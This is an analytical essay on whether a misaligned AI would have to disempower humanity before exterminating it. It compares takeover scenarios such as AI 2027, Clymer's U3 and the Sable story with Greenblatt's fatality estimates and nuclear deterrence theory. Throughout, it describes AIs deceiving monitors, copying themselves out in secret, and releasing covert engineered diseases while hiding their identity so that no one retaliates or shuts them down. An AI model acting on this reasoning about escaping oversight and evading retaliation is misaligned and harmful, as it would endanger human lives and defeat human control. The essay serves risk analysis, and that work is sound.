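# Whether exterminating humanity presupposes first disempowering it

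## What does it mean to say that extermination requires disempowerment first?

A misaligned artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Researchers who study the most extreme risks from such systems worry most about extermination and disempowerment. Extermination is the deliberate killing of every human being. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future or to resist whoever does, whether or not people die. Some writers treat these as stages, in which an AI first disempowers people and only then, if it has a reason to, kills them. Others think an AI could start killing while governments and armies still function.

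The essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives a version of the first story. Within a few years, the rival powers have all moved their economies and militaries onto robotic systems, and people can no longer follow events without extensive AI help. The AI then falsifies what human experts see on their monitoring screens, much as the Stuxnet computer worm fed false readings to technicians at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. By then humanity has lost control, and the AI has many ways to kill people if it wants to.

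Now suppose an AI governs nobody. No army obeys it and no ministry depends on it, but it causes the release of an engineered disease. The attack is covert, meaning that while it takes effect, the victims don't know that it is happening or don't know who is behind it. For weeks, parliaments sit, soldiers follow their officers, and an engineer could still cut the power to the AI's servers. People could in principle retaliate, meaning act to punish the attacker or interrupt the attack, but nobody yet knows that there is anything to retaliate against.

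Both stories can end with no one alive, but they differ in what happens before that and what the AI must be able to do.

### Power over people and power to do things

Much of the disagreement comes from different senses of the word "power". The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two. "Power over" someone is, roughly, the ability to get that person to do things they would not otherwise do, and "power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. A basketball coach who sets the training regime has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and benefit. Bales calls illegitimate power over people "domination". He uses "incapacitation" for losing the power to build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and social ties, and "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over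 the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictatorship would not count as disenfranchisement, because a human would still make the decisions.

Disempowerment, as defined above, is closest to disenfranchisement, but it also includes losing the power to resist. Bales imagines a future in which AI systems control most of the galaxy and humans keep the Earth, because humans hold weapons so destructive, and so well protected against a first strike, that attacking them is not worth the risk. Humanity has no say in the broadest course of civilisation, but it runs its own affairs and can retaliate. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call this disempowerment. When the question is whether an AI could start killing, it cannot count as disempowerment, because people who can deter an attacker still have the power to resist.

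The two senses also differ in whether one party's gain is another's loss. When someone gains illegitimate power over others, those others thereby lose power. But someone can gain power to do things without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while everyone else grows healthier. Bales uses this difference to reject a quick argument that humans will lose power because AIs will gain it and one party's gain in power is another's loss. The premise that AIs will gain power is about power to, but one party's gain is another's loss only with power over.

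It is easy to make a similar mistake about extermination by assuming that an AI that can kill everyone can also rule everyone. The ability to kill everyone is a power to do something. But killing people does not make them do anything, so on Bales's definition this ability is not by itself power over them. Showing that the AI could also rule everyone takes a further argument.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling drew a related distinction for states. A country with enough military force may not need to bargain, because it can "exterminate, disarm and disable, confine" without appealing to the enemy's wishes. In bargaining, each side has to make the other prefer an outcome it can accept. Schelling counts disarming and confining, like killing, among the things that force alone can do. An AI could therefore disempower living people in at least two ways. It might command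 them, which requires their obedience, or it might disarm and confine them, which does not. An AI that nobody obeys could still do the second, so anyone who thinks an AI might be able to exterminate people but unable to disempower them while they are alive has to rule out both.

### Extermination, mass killing and takeover

Extermination leaves no survivors, which makes it very different from mass killing, the deliberate killing of a large share of humanity, even when the death toll runs to billions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses this difference. People live scattered across the globe and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to reach everyone who was left. The paper distinguishes three extreme endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse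 of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. These can overlap and "need not occur in a fixed order". This conceptual distinction means that evidence for one endpoint is not automatically evidence for another, but it leaves open whether any real AI could cause extinction without first disempowering humanity.

Takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power, is one of several routes to disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described another in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises it as a process in which machines gradually replace people in economic, political and cultural systems, these systems stop serving human interests, and people lose control of their civilisation without being conquered.

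Nor does takeover settle whether people die. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and that literal extinction would be around 25% likely. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are worth little as forecasts. The breakdown is more useful. Greenblatt keeps apart three reasons why people might die:

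- killing them helps the AI to seize power or to hold on to it;
- the AI's industrial expansion makes the Earth unliveable, or sweeps people aside, after it has won;
- the AI actively wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

Industrial expansion accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points. Those deaths would come after the loss of power and would mostly be by-products, so much of the extinction Greenblatt has in mind is not extermination in the strict sense. He puts the chance of extinction through the takeover itself at about 5%, given that industrial expansion has not already caused it. On these guesses, humans would usually lose power first and die later. But Greenblatt's estimates assume a takeover, so they don't measure how likely an AI is to start killing without one.

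Other definitions in the field do not specify an order. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs could win against the whole of humanity, and he explained "defeat" as meaning that we could "all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Any one of the three counts as defeat, so a reader can accept that AI could defeat humanity without having a view on whether it would have to enslave or contain people before killing them.

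### Three readings of the claim

The statement that extermination requires disempowerment first can mean at least three things. The trivial one is that every completed extermination ends in disempowerment, because dead people have no power. Bales allows for an exception when he writes that "nonexistence typically precludes influence". He includes "typically" because people might leave behind a plan that AI systems carry out in their absence, so that humanity would in a sense go on directing events.

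The order claim is stronger, holding that humanity must lose its power to resist before the killing starts. It is appealing because force invites retaliation. Bales points out that humans under attack would plausibly try to shut down the attacking system, with help from any AI systems they still controlled, and that if several AIs were competing, humans might find allies among them. He is discussing AIs that use force to gain power over people, but an AI that set out to kill people would face the same danger, at least once they knew what was happening.

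The capability claim is that any AI able to exterminate humanity must also be able to disempower people without killing them, for example by ruling, disarming or confining them. It does not imply that disempowerment would happen first.

It is tempting to slide from the trivial reading to the order claim. Three moments show why the step fails. Let *S* be the moment the killing starts, *L* the moment humanity loses its power to resist for good, and *F* the moment the last person dies. Since the dead cannot resist, *L* comes no later than *F*. That is all the trivial reading provides:

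*L* ≤ *F*

The order claim needs something else:

*L* < *S*

Killing billions of people takes time, so *S* comes well before *F*, and *L* can fall between them. In the story of the hidden disease, people begin to die while every government is working, institutions fail some weeks later, and the last survivors die later still. Here *L* ≤ *F* is true and *L* < *S* is false. This one coherent case is enough to show that the second does not follow from the first, but not that such an attack would work. People might always find out in time and destroy the attacker, or too many might survive. Whether either would happen depends on facts about detection, weapons and the AI's own needs, which can't be derived from a definition.

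A fairer test of whether humanity had already lost its power to resist is what people could do at *S* if they learned who was attacking them. If they could still wreck the attacker's machines, they had not lost that power, even if it was too late to save themselves. If they could do nothing even with full knowledge, the case fits the order claim. By this test, a government with a loyal army and access to the AI's power supply can still resist, even if it does nothing because it does not know it is under attack. A defender of the order claim might answer that if nobody could have stopped the disease, humanity had already lost its power to resist on the day of the release. But then any successful attack would prove that its victims were powerless beforehand, and no possible event could count against the order claim.

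The shift to the capability claim is harder to spot because it starts from something true. If killing people counts as disempowering them, any AI that can exterminate humanity can thereby disempower it, so disempowerment is never harder than extermination. As AI systems improve, the ability to disempower humanity may arrive before the ability to exterminate it or at the same time, but not later.

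If killing counts as a way of disempowering people, an AI is able to disempower humanity if it can kill everyone, cripple humanity's resistance by killing many, or rule, disarm or confine people while they live. An AI that can exterminate humanity meets this description through killing alone. This differs from the capability claim because it doesn't imply that the AI is skilled at anything else. Similarly, a saboteur who can sink a ship can keep it from reaching port, but may have no idea how to steer it. If killing does not count as disempowering, it no longer follows that extermination is at least as hard as disempowerment, and controlling living people might turn out to be harder than killing them.

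The order claim and the capability claim are also independent of each other, since an AI might be able to rule people and still kill them without ruling them first. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a motive: humanity could build another superintelligence, and killing humans might be easier than making all the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. Bales gives a related reason. He describes a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, in which an AI is strong enough to gain power over people but still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance. He leaves open whether this zone exists, but an AI above it would have little to gain from governing anyone.

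The order claim can also be true while the capability claim is false. Even if humanity must lose its power before any killing can start, the AI that does the killing need not be the one that took the power away. People might have handed over their power bit by bit, in the way Kulveit and his co-authors describe, or lost it to some other system. The order claim implies the capability claim only if an exterminator has to do all the disempowering by itself.

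### What depends on the answer

Most outcomes on this scale need several abilities at once, and become possible only when an AI acquires the last of them, the binding capability. One commenter on *Stuxnet, not Skynet* wrote that the hard part, at the stage the essay describes, is "automating the economy, not actually killing us". If that is right, an AI would have the means to kill everyone early, and self-sufficiency, the ability to keep its power supply, chips and machines running without human labour, would come last. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that an AI that killed everyone before making sure it could sustain itself would be risking its future on untested skills. This is a reason to wait only if the AI cares about what happens to it afterwards.

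Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements over the death toll after a takeover should change what anyone does, which seems reasonable for his question. Whether killing can come first matters more in practice because it affects what to look for while prevention is still possible. If the order claim holds, keeping human control over armies, power stations and data centres would protect against killing as well as subjection, and a visible loss of that control would be a warning. If the order claim fails but the capability claim holds, that warning may never come. Tests for the skills of ruling, such as persuading officials or infiltrating institutions, would still provide some evidence about the risk of extermination, because any AI able to exterminate humanity would also be able to disempower people some other way.

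If both claims fail, an AI that is poor at politics and commands no one might still be able to kill everyone. Evaluators who looked mainly for signs of manipulation and power-seeking would then be measuring the wrong abilities. They would need to watch for the abilities that contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and for those an AI needs to kill the survivors and keep running without people to maintain it.

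## In what order do published scenarios put killing and loss of power?

Several writers have described how a misaligned AI might kill most or all of humanity, some almost month by month. Their scenarios differ in when people lose the power to resist and in why the AI kills them. None of the writers set out to settle whether disempowerment has to come first, so readers have to infer the order from the plots.

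### Killing after humanity has lost

The clearest case in which disempowerment comes first is the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its AI system Agent-4 is working against it, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising senior officials and members of Congress. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps gaining influence through lobbying and office politics. According to the scenario, this was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

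The killing starts in mid-2030. Before then, the United States and China let their AIs direct a huge military build-up, and by the end of 2028 the new factories are producing a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival. By this point everyone knows that the AIs would win a fight, and the AIs have captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people would not resist. In the notation used earlier, *L*, the moment humanity permanently loses its power to resist, falls around the end of 2027, and *S*, the start of the killing, comes about two and a half years later.

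Consensus-1 already has power and kills people because it wants the space they occupy. Its factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean, and it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. After about three months, it finds the remaining people too much of an impediment and kills most of them with a hidden biological attack. Drones then kill the few survivors, such as those in bunkers and submarines. The economy carries on because robots already do the work. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has criticised the biological attack step for underrating human defences.

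This attack is covert even though its victims could not have fought back. The use of a hidden weapon therefore does not by itself show that humanity could still have resisted when the killing began.

Consensus-1 can follow this order because it risks very little by waiting. It has no competitor, people keep giving it more power, and its chance of success improves with each delay. An AI with a rival close behind would risk more by waiting.

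### Killing as a way of taking power

In Josh Clymer's 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI called U3 secretly controls its developer's data centres, and copies of it run in Israel, China and Russia. But rival AIs are getting stronger every day, and U3 doesn't have time to wait for governments to put it in charge of their armies and industries. It chooses mass killing as an "equalizer". If modern society collapsed, humans would have as little physical control over the world as U3 does, and U3 expects to rebuild faster than anyone else.

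U3 also expects people to fight back. An engineered pandemic would not reach crews in nuclear submarines or pilots in sealed shelters, and the surviving military forces could destroy U3's new industrial bases. U3 therefore first tricks the United States and China into a war that uses up most of their conventional long-range missiles, so the first people to die in the story are killed by other people. Clymer's dates for the war and the pandemic are slightly inconsistent, but the war clearly comes first.

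When the pandemic begins, no government obeys U3. By the time 20% of the world's population has died, U3 is offering heads of state vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender. Russia accepts. The United States and China ignore the offer, fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and use their few remaining long-range missiles against U3's suspected bases. U3 survives and slowly outproduces them. By January 2027, only 3% of the population is alive, which would be roughly 250 million people. Human recruits staff U3's production lines until 2031, when robots outnumber human labourers. U3 could then kill the survivors, but it still has "a grain of morality" and keeps them in glass domes.

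Before any of this happens, the narrator of Clymer's story remarks that "humanity has already lost". But two governments can still launch a nuclear strike, and they go on to do so. People therefore still have the power to resist, judged by what they could do if they knew who was attacking them. The killing comes before the loss of power and helps to cause it.

In the scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mass killing also comes before takeover, but for a different purpose. According to SuperSummary's study guide, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, Galvanic, and secretly runs it on 2,000 graphics processors. It also replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with a version of its own design, so people all over the world end up using a system that works for Sable. Sable makes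 money, recruits helpers and sabotages rival developers, but it can't reach some military AI laboratories because their networks are cut off from the outside.

A comparison by AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, quotes the book's pages on the replacement of Sable-mini and the passage in which Sable builds a specialised biomedical AI.

Sable wants to weaken human control, but it still depends on human infrastructure and the people who maintain it. It therefore wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save, not one that kills everyone. After the outbreak, people devote every graphics processor in the world to running Sable-mini, because it can design a cure for each patient. Six months later, 10% of the world's population has died, AI researchers at an especially high rate, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The illness later returns,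 and factories begin making humanoid robots to replace the dead.

U3 kills people to break the states that could attack it. Sable kills a much smaller share of the population, to make the survivors depend on its help and hand over computers and jobs they would otherwise have kept. In Bales's terms, Sable gains power over the survivors.

Extinction comes later in SuperSummary's account of the book. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself, and it quickly becomes far more intelligent than any human. It then develops technology that makes both human workers and ordinary robots unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, though they might also die as a side effect, for instance when heat from its power plants boils the oceans. If *F* is again the moment the last person dies,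 the order is:

*S* < *L* < *F*

People begin to die while humanity can still resist, humanity loses the ability to resist while many are still alive, and the last people die afterwards. Whether disempowerment came first therefore depends on whether one compares it with the first deaths or with the extinction.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't treat the plague as essential. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone almost straight to superintelligence, with no plague and no period in which people and robots work side by side. Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die, but the order of events could be quite different.

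### Accounts that leave the order open

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* describes a much faster ending. AI Impacts quotes its best-known line, which says that losing to a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". Yudkowsky's example AI governs nobody before the killing. It has internet access and the help of a person who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI. It uses these to develop machinery that doesn't depend on human industry, then kills everyone at once with it. The same technology also replaces human labour, which would answer AI Impacts' objection that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself as well.

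The essay's scenario is compatible with either order, so it is hard to say whether the killing or the loss of power comes first. Every parliament and army is intact until the last second, which suggests that the killing comes first. But the order depends on whether people could still have stopped the AI had someone learned the truth a minute earlier. If destroying a few data centres would still have crippled it, people had the power to resist until they died. If its machinery had already spread everywhere and needed no one to maintain it, they had lost that power without noticing.

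Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes also leaves the order open, for a different reason. He argues that AIs could win without being any cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of

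10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

These AIs are vulnerable because people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects them first to acquire one or more "AI headquarters", where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent the property, or a government might agree to protect it. The AIs might also use their developer's servers while appearing to work normally. A headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

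A protected base makes the AIs hard to attack but does not disempower anyone else, just as a state with a good deterrent leaves its neighbours able to govern themselves and fight. Karnofsky's first step therefore does not show that disempowerment comes first, because that would require the victims to be helpless before they are killed. The order depends on the next step in his account. The AIs might disable or take control of most of the world's military equipment, which could leave people helpless before anyone died. They might instead use extremely powerful weapons, including biological ones, against countries that could still fight back, or they might do both. Because he counts enslavement and containment as defeat, the AIs might not need to kill people at all.

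### How the five accounts compare

| Account | What the AI controls before the first death | What the killing is for | What happens to survivors | Who runs the machines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, which AI Impacts quotes | No government or army; machinery of its own that nobody knows about | Winning a conflict with humanity | There are none | The AI's own machinery |
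| Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes | Protected bases with servers and factories, and possibly weapons | One possible way to defeat humanity | The AIs might enslave or confine them | Not specified, though the AIs have robots and human allies |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Governments, media, weapons and a robot economy | Clearing people out of the way of expansion | Drones kill them | Robots |
| Clymer | Its developer's data centres, hidden bases and some human recruits, but no government | Breaking states so that it can outbuild them | About 3% remain, and U3 later keeps them in domes | Human recruits, then mostly robots |
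| Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in SuperSummary's account | A hidden copy of itself, a model in worldwide use and human helpers | Weakening human control while keeping the infrastructure and workers it needs | They work alongside robots and die later | People and robots, then the AI's own new technology |

The accounts differ mainly in how much the AI needs the killing. Consensus-1 has already won and has time to spare, so it kills late and gains little except land. U3 is short of time and physical strength, so it kills early and needs the deaths to win. Sable falls between them, as it gains power through one wave of killing and has little use for the survivors by the time they die.

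The table also suggests that whether anyone is left alive depends more on whether the AI still needs human labour than on whether it controls governments, though five accounts are too few to establish a rule. In every account where an AI kills everyone, it already has machines that can work without people. U3 and Sable still depend on human labour when they start killing, and both leave many people alive. U3 spares the survivors even after it acquires enough robots to replace them, so having the machines allows an AI to do without people but doesn't give it a reason to exterminate them.

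### Greenblatt's estimates

In notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on some of these differences. He guesses that, given a takeover, there is a 25% chance of extinction and 50% of people die in expectation. The second figure averages over outcomes in which almost nobody dies and outcomes in which everyone does. He puts the chance of extinction from later industrial expansion at 15%, from AIs that actively want people dead at 4%, and from the takeover itself, if expansion has not caused extinction, at 5%.

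Because of that condition, the last figure applies to only 85% of cases and adds about 4 percentage points. The sum is then about 23%, which is close enough to his rounded 25%. For the death toll, he takes the 25% chance that everyone dies and adds the other 75% of cases, in which he expects about 35% of people to die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

These figures are judgements, since nobody has data on what happens after an AI takeover, and a different guess at one step can change the result a great deal. For example, Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, perhaps because they care slightly or because someone else with power would reward them for it. He expects a small motive to be enough about 80% of the time, because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month. He therefore puts the chance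 that such motives exist and suffice at around 70%. But a reader who replied to the Redwood Research post, and who shared much of this reasoning, could not put the chance of even a little caring above 10–15%. Replacing the 85% with the reader's figure lowers the 70% to 12% at most.

Greenblatt's breakdown is still useful because the takeover's share of the harm depends on whether one counts deaths or extinctions. He expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. He expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people in the cases where expansion has not caused extinction, or about 21% overall. (These deaths overlap with those from other causes, so the figures can't be added.) The takeover's expected death toll is not far below that of expansion, but the takeover accounts for less than a third as much extinction risk. On his guesses, killing to take power would usually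 be mass killing that leaves survivors, as in the stories of U3 and Sable.

Greenblatt also thinks that weaker AIs would probably kill a larger fraction of people, because they would find it harder to secure power in other ways. An AI as dominant as Consensus-1 doesn't need to kill anyone to stay in charge, but one in U3's position may see no other way to win. However, Greenblatt also mentions that an AI that isn't yet dominant may want human allies for a while, and killing fewer people could help to keep them.

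A small amount of concern for people could save them from an AI's industrial expansion, because the AI would give up almost nothing by sparing them. It would protect them much less during a takeover if killing them improved the AI's chance of winning. Clymer's U3, for example, kills most of humanity while its victory is in doubt, then looks after the survivors once they no longer threaten it.

### What a scenario can establish

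A coherent story can show that an order of events is conceivable. The Sable scenario shows this for killing that begins before the loss of power, as did the earlier example of the hidden disease. Stories like *AI 2027* show that the loss of power can come first, but no number of them could show that it has to. That would require explaining why every attack on people who can still resist would fail, and a story in which the AI never attempts such an attack doesn't explain this.

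A story can also show that an attack is conceivable without showing that it is feasible, because the writer can let the AI solve whatever problem the plot requires. Clymer calls his story a nightmare, not a prediction, and says his guesses about this kind of scenario are probably "wildly off". U3's victory is therefore weak evidence that a real AI could survive the retaliation he describes.

*AI 2027* has a better claim to be a forecast, because it aimed for predictive accuracy and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Even so, its authors compare guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they are not particularly attached to this version of events.

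Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Part II*, another page of their book's supplement, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths may lead to it. Each added detail makes any one path less likely. If a plot depends on eight independent choices, each with a 70% chance of going the way the author describes, the whole sequence has a chance of less than 6%.

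The book compares humanity to someone playing against the chess program Stockfish, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Whether people would die before or after losing the power to resist is a detail of this kind, like whether the player loses the queen before the rooks. So someone could share Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone without having a firm view about the order.

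Counting how many writers choose each order would not help either, because the accounts are not independent. Clymer thanks Kokotajlo, Larsen and Greenblatt for conversations that inspired his story. Writers also have to keep their stories believable, which can affect the plot. Yudkowsky and Soares slowed Sable down partly because a faster story would have felt less plausible, and the extra time makes room for the plague.

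The dates in these scenarios matter less than they might seem to. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence at publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later. The note doesn't change the order of events. Clymer's scenario placed a war and a pandemic in the summer of 2026, which has passed without either. That counts against his timetable, which he never offered as a forecast, but a later AI could face the same choice between waiting and attacking.

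The stories are more useful for finding out which assumptions produce the order. If Agent-5 had expected in December 2027 that a hostile rival would overtake it within weeks, a risky attack might have looked better than years of lobbying. If U3 had faced no rivals, it could have waited for governments to give it control of their armies and factories, as they do in *AI 2027*. In both cases, changing the AI's deadline could reverse the order without changing its goals. Whether an AI in a hurry could win depends on what people could do to it after the first deaths.

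## Could an AI start mass killing while people can still strike back?

To strike back, people have to notice the attack, identify the attacker, reach it with something that can hurt or stop it, and act in time. An AI that starts killing while governments and armies still function escapes retaliation if any one of these steps fails, and it may be able to make one fail without interfering with anyone's weapons.

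Suppose *n* is the chance that people notice the attack, *i* the chance that they then identify the author, *r* the chance that they can reach it once they know who it is, and *t* the chance that they manage all this in time. The chance of successful retaliation is then

*P* = *n* × *i* × *r* × *t*

If each of the four probabilities is 90%, retaliation succeeds about 66% of the time. If the attacker hides its identity well enough to cut *i* to 10% and nothing else changes, that falls to about 7%. The numbers are invented, but they show how little a well-armed defender may threaten an attacker it can't identify.

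Governments have failed to notice real attacks and have blamed the wrong people for them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to model one defender facing several possible attackers, mainly in cyberwarfare, and gives examples of the errors it covers. Stuxnet disrupted centrifuges at Natanz for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. When hackers broke into American military networks in 1998, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Defenders also see attacks that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt on its voter database, but hackers hired by the party's Michigan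 branch had simulated the attack. False alarms help real attackers, because a defender who expects many of them will hesitate when an attack is real.

An attacker's chance of escaping blame also depends on who else might have done it. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more willing to attack. If an AI caused an epidemic, people would also have to consider hostile states, terrorist groups, careless laboratories and a natural outbreak as possible causes. They would be more likely to suspect an AI if they had already caught AIs attacking people.

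### Stopping an attacker and punishing it

Retaliation can punish an attacker or interrupt the attack. Punishment protects people only if the attacker expects it and holds back, while interruption can help even when unexpected. Schelling similarly distinguished hurting an enemy from using force on it. Force works "against weeds or floods as well as against armies", but hurting requires a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose.

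Destroying an AI's servers stops it by force, whether or not it minds. A threat to destroy them works only on an AI that cares about its own survival, or about something it has to survive to achieve. An attacker might also doubt that dying people would carry out a threat of revenge, because revenge would save nobody. It has less reason to doubt a threat against its servers, because people would want to destroy them anyway to stop it from attacking the survivors.

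Doctors can treat patients and governments can close schools while everyone still believes an outbreak is natural, and this may save many lives. But people have to know who released the disease before they can stop the attacker from striking again, sabotaging hospitals or building up its own forces. A covert attack therefore prevents a counter-attack mainly by hiding who the attacker is. People may also take longer to notice the attack, since they can see thousands of sick patients without realising that anyone caused the outbreak. Both delays use up time people need to act. They still have the means to reach the attacker, however, so by the test adopted at the start, humanity has not yet lost its power to resist.

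How long people have to strike back depends partly on how fast the AI can grow. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on the strategic drawbacks of trying to destroy humanity, describes a hypothetical attack that leaves people much weaker but still slightly more powerful than the AI. The AI then grows faster than people recover, and overtakes them. People might still win if they identified the AI as the attacker before that point, but if they identified it a year later, they might be unable to do much about it. People can therefore lose the ability to retaliate effectively long before the last of them dies.

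### Why an open attacker has to disarm its enemy

In the 1950s, many Western commentators believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war almost impossible. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that they were confusing having weapons with being able to use them after an enemy had struck. To deter an attack, a country needs "a capability to strike second".

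The commentator Richard Rovere had suggested that aggression would still be folly for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles if the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten different places in very strong shelters, the chance that one would survive an attack was about one in a million. Survival was only one of six hurdles. A retaliating force has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents. After an attack, it has to survive, get a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the enemy's defences and destroy the target despite any shelters or evacuation.

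This reasoning explains much of the order claim's appeal. A visible attacker with something to lose would be foolish to kill a country's people without disabling its second-strike forces first or at the same time. An AI running in known data centres would be even more exposed than a nuclear state, because one person with access to the power supply might be able to stop it. Before killing openly, it would have to put itself out of people's reach or take away their means of reaching it. Clymer's U3 does some of both before it releases its disease.

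Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, pointed out that weapons that can devastate a population but can't hit the enemy's strategic forces give neither side much temptation to strike first. A disease is largely a weapon of this kind, because it may kill some of the people who operate the missiles but leaves the missiles intact. It is therefore a poor way to begin a war for an attacker whose location everyone knows.

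Retaliation also depends on knowing who attacked, which none of Wohlstetter's six hurdles covers. *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden 2020) notes that early writers on deterrence assumed the enemy was known, which caused little trouble while the Cold War had two main opponents. If the attacker is hidden, a retaliating force might survive and be able to get through any defences, but its commanders would not know where to send it.

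In the simplest case, deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the defender correctly identifies the attacker. If people would certainly destroy an AI once they had identified it, but had only a 5% chance of identifying it in time, anonymity would reduce the AI's risk of destruction from 100% to 5% without disarming anyone. The claim that disempowerment must come first therefore looks strong for attackers that act openly and have something to lose, and much weaker for attackers that can stay anonymous until people can no longer respond.

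Practices that make nuclear war less likely could give a hidden attacker more time. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that a country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack is safer partly because it can wait before responding. Its leaders can check whether an explosion was an accident, an enemy's attack or a third party's mischief, and the enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Careful leaders would presumably also wait if they didn't know who had caused an epidemic. Waiting would be right if the alternative was to bomb an innocent country, but the disease would keep spreading while they investigated.

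Less careful leaders might hit the wrong target. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how a small initial chance of war might grow as each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. Two nuclear powers that suspected each other of releasing the disease could be in that position. Their second-strike forces would then protect neither from the AI, and might kill many of the people who had survived the disease.

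### An attacker that demands nothing

Blagden thinks writers on cyberwarfare exaggerate the problem of attribution. A coercer wants its victim to behave differently, so it has to reveal something about what it values, and the victim can threaten that thing without knowing who the coercer is. For example, if Russia suffered an anonymous cyberattack and knew only that some NATO country was responsible, it could retaliate against an interest that all NATO countries share.

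An AI that wants everyone dead can stay silent, because it doesn't need to change anyone's behaviour. One that wants to rule people or bargain with them has to communicate with them at some point, which makes secrecy harder. U3, for example, reveals itself when it offers governments vaccines in exchange for surrender.

Even if the attacker stayed silent, investigators could still ask who would gain from the deaths. Hardly any government would gain from a disease that killed its own citizens as fast as everyone else's, so an attack that seemed to target all of humanity would give people some reason to suspect an AI or an apocalyptic sect.

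Governments also would not need to know which AI was responsible. All AI systems need chips and electricity, so if governments suspected an AI, they could shut down every large data centre. This extends Blagden's argument about shared interests, and it has the drawback he warns about, that retaliation also harms the innocent. Hospitals and food distributors rely on many of the same computers and would lose them in the middle of an epidemic. The shutdown might not stop an AI that had hidden copies of itself elsewhere. Governments would probably want more than suspicion before trying this, which again would give the AI time.

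Some AI researchers already want computing hardware to play a role in deterrence. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later set of recommendations from the team behind *AI 2027*, relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" as a stabilising deterrent and includes credible ways to trigger it. Such an arrangement would make an AI easier to strike, whoever the arrangement was mainly meant to deter. People would still have to decide to use it, and their decision would depend on who they believed was attacking them.

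### How long it takes to identify an attacker

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed people secretly while controlling neither the police nor the army. On 27 June 1994, its members attacked a residential area of Matsumoto and killed seven people. The harm was obvious at once, but police suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident who had reported the emergency and whose wife was among the badly injured. They searched his home, and newspapers treated him as the likely culprit.

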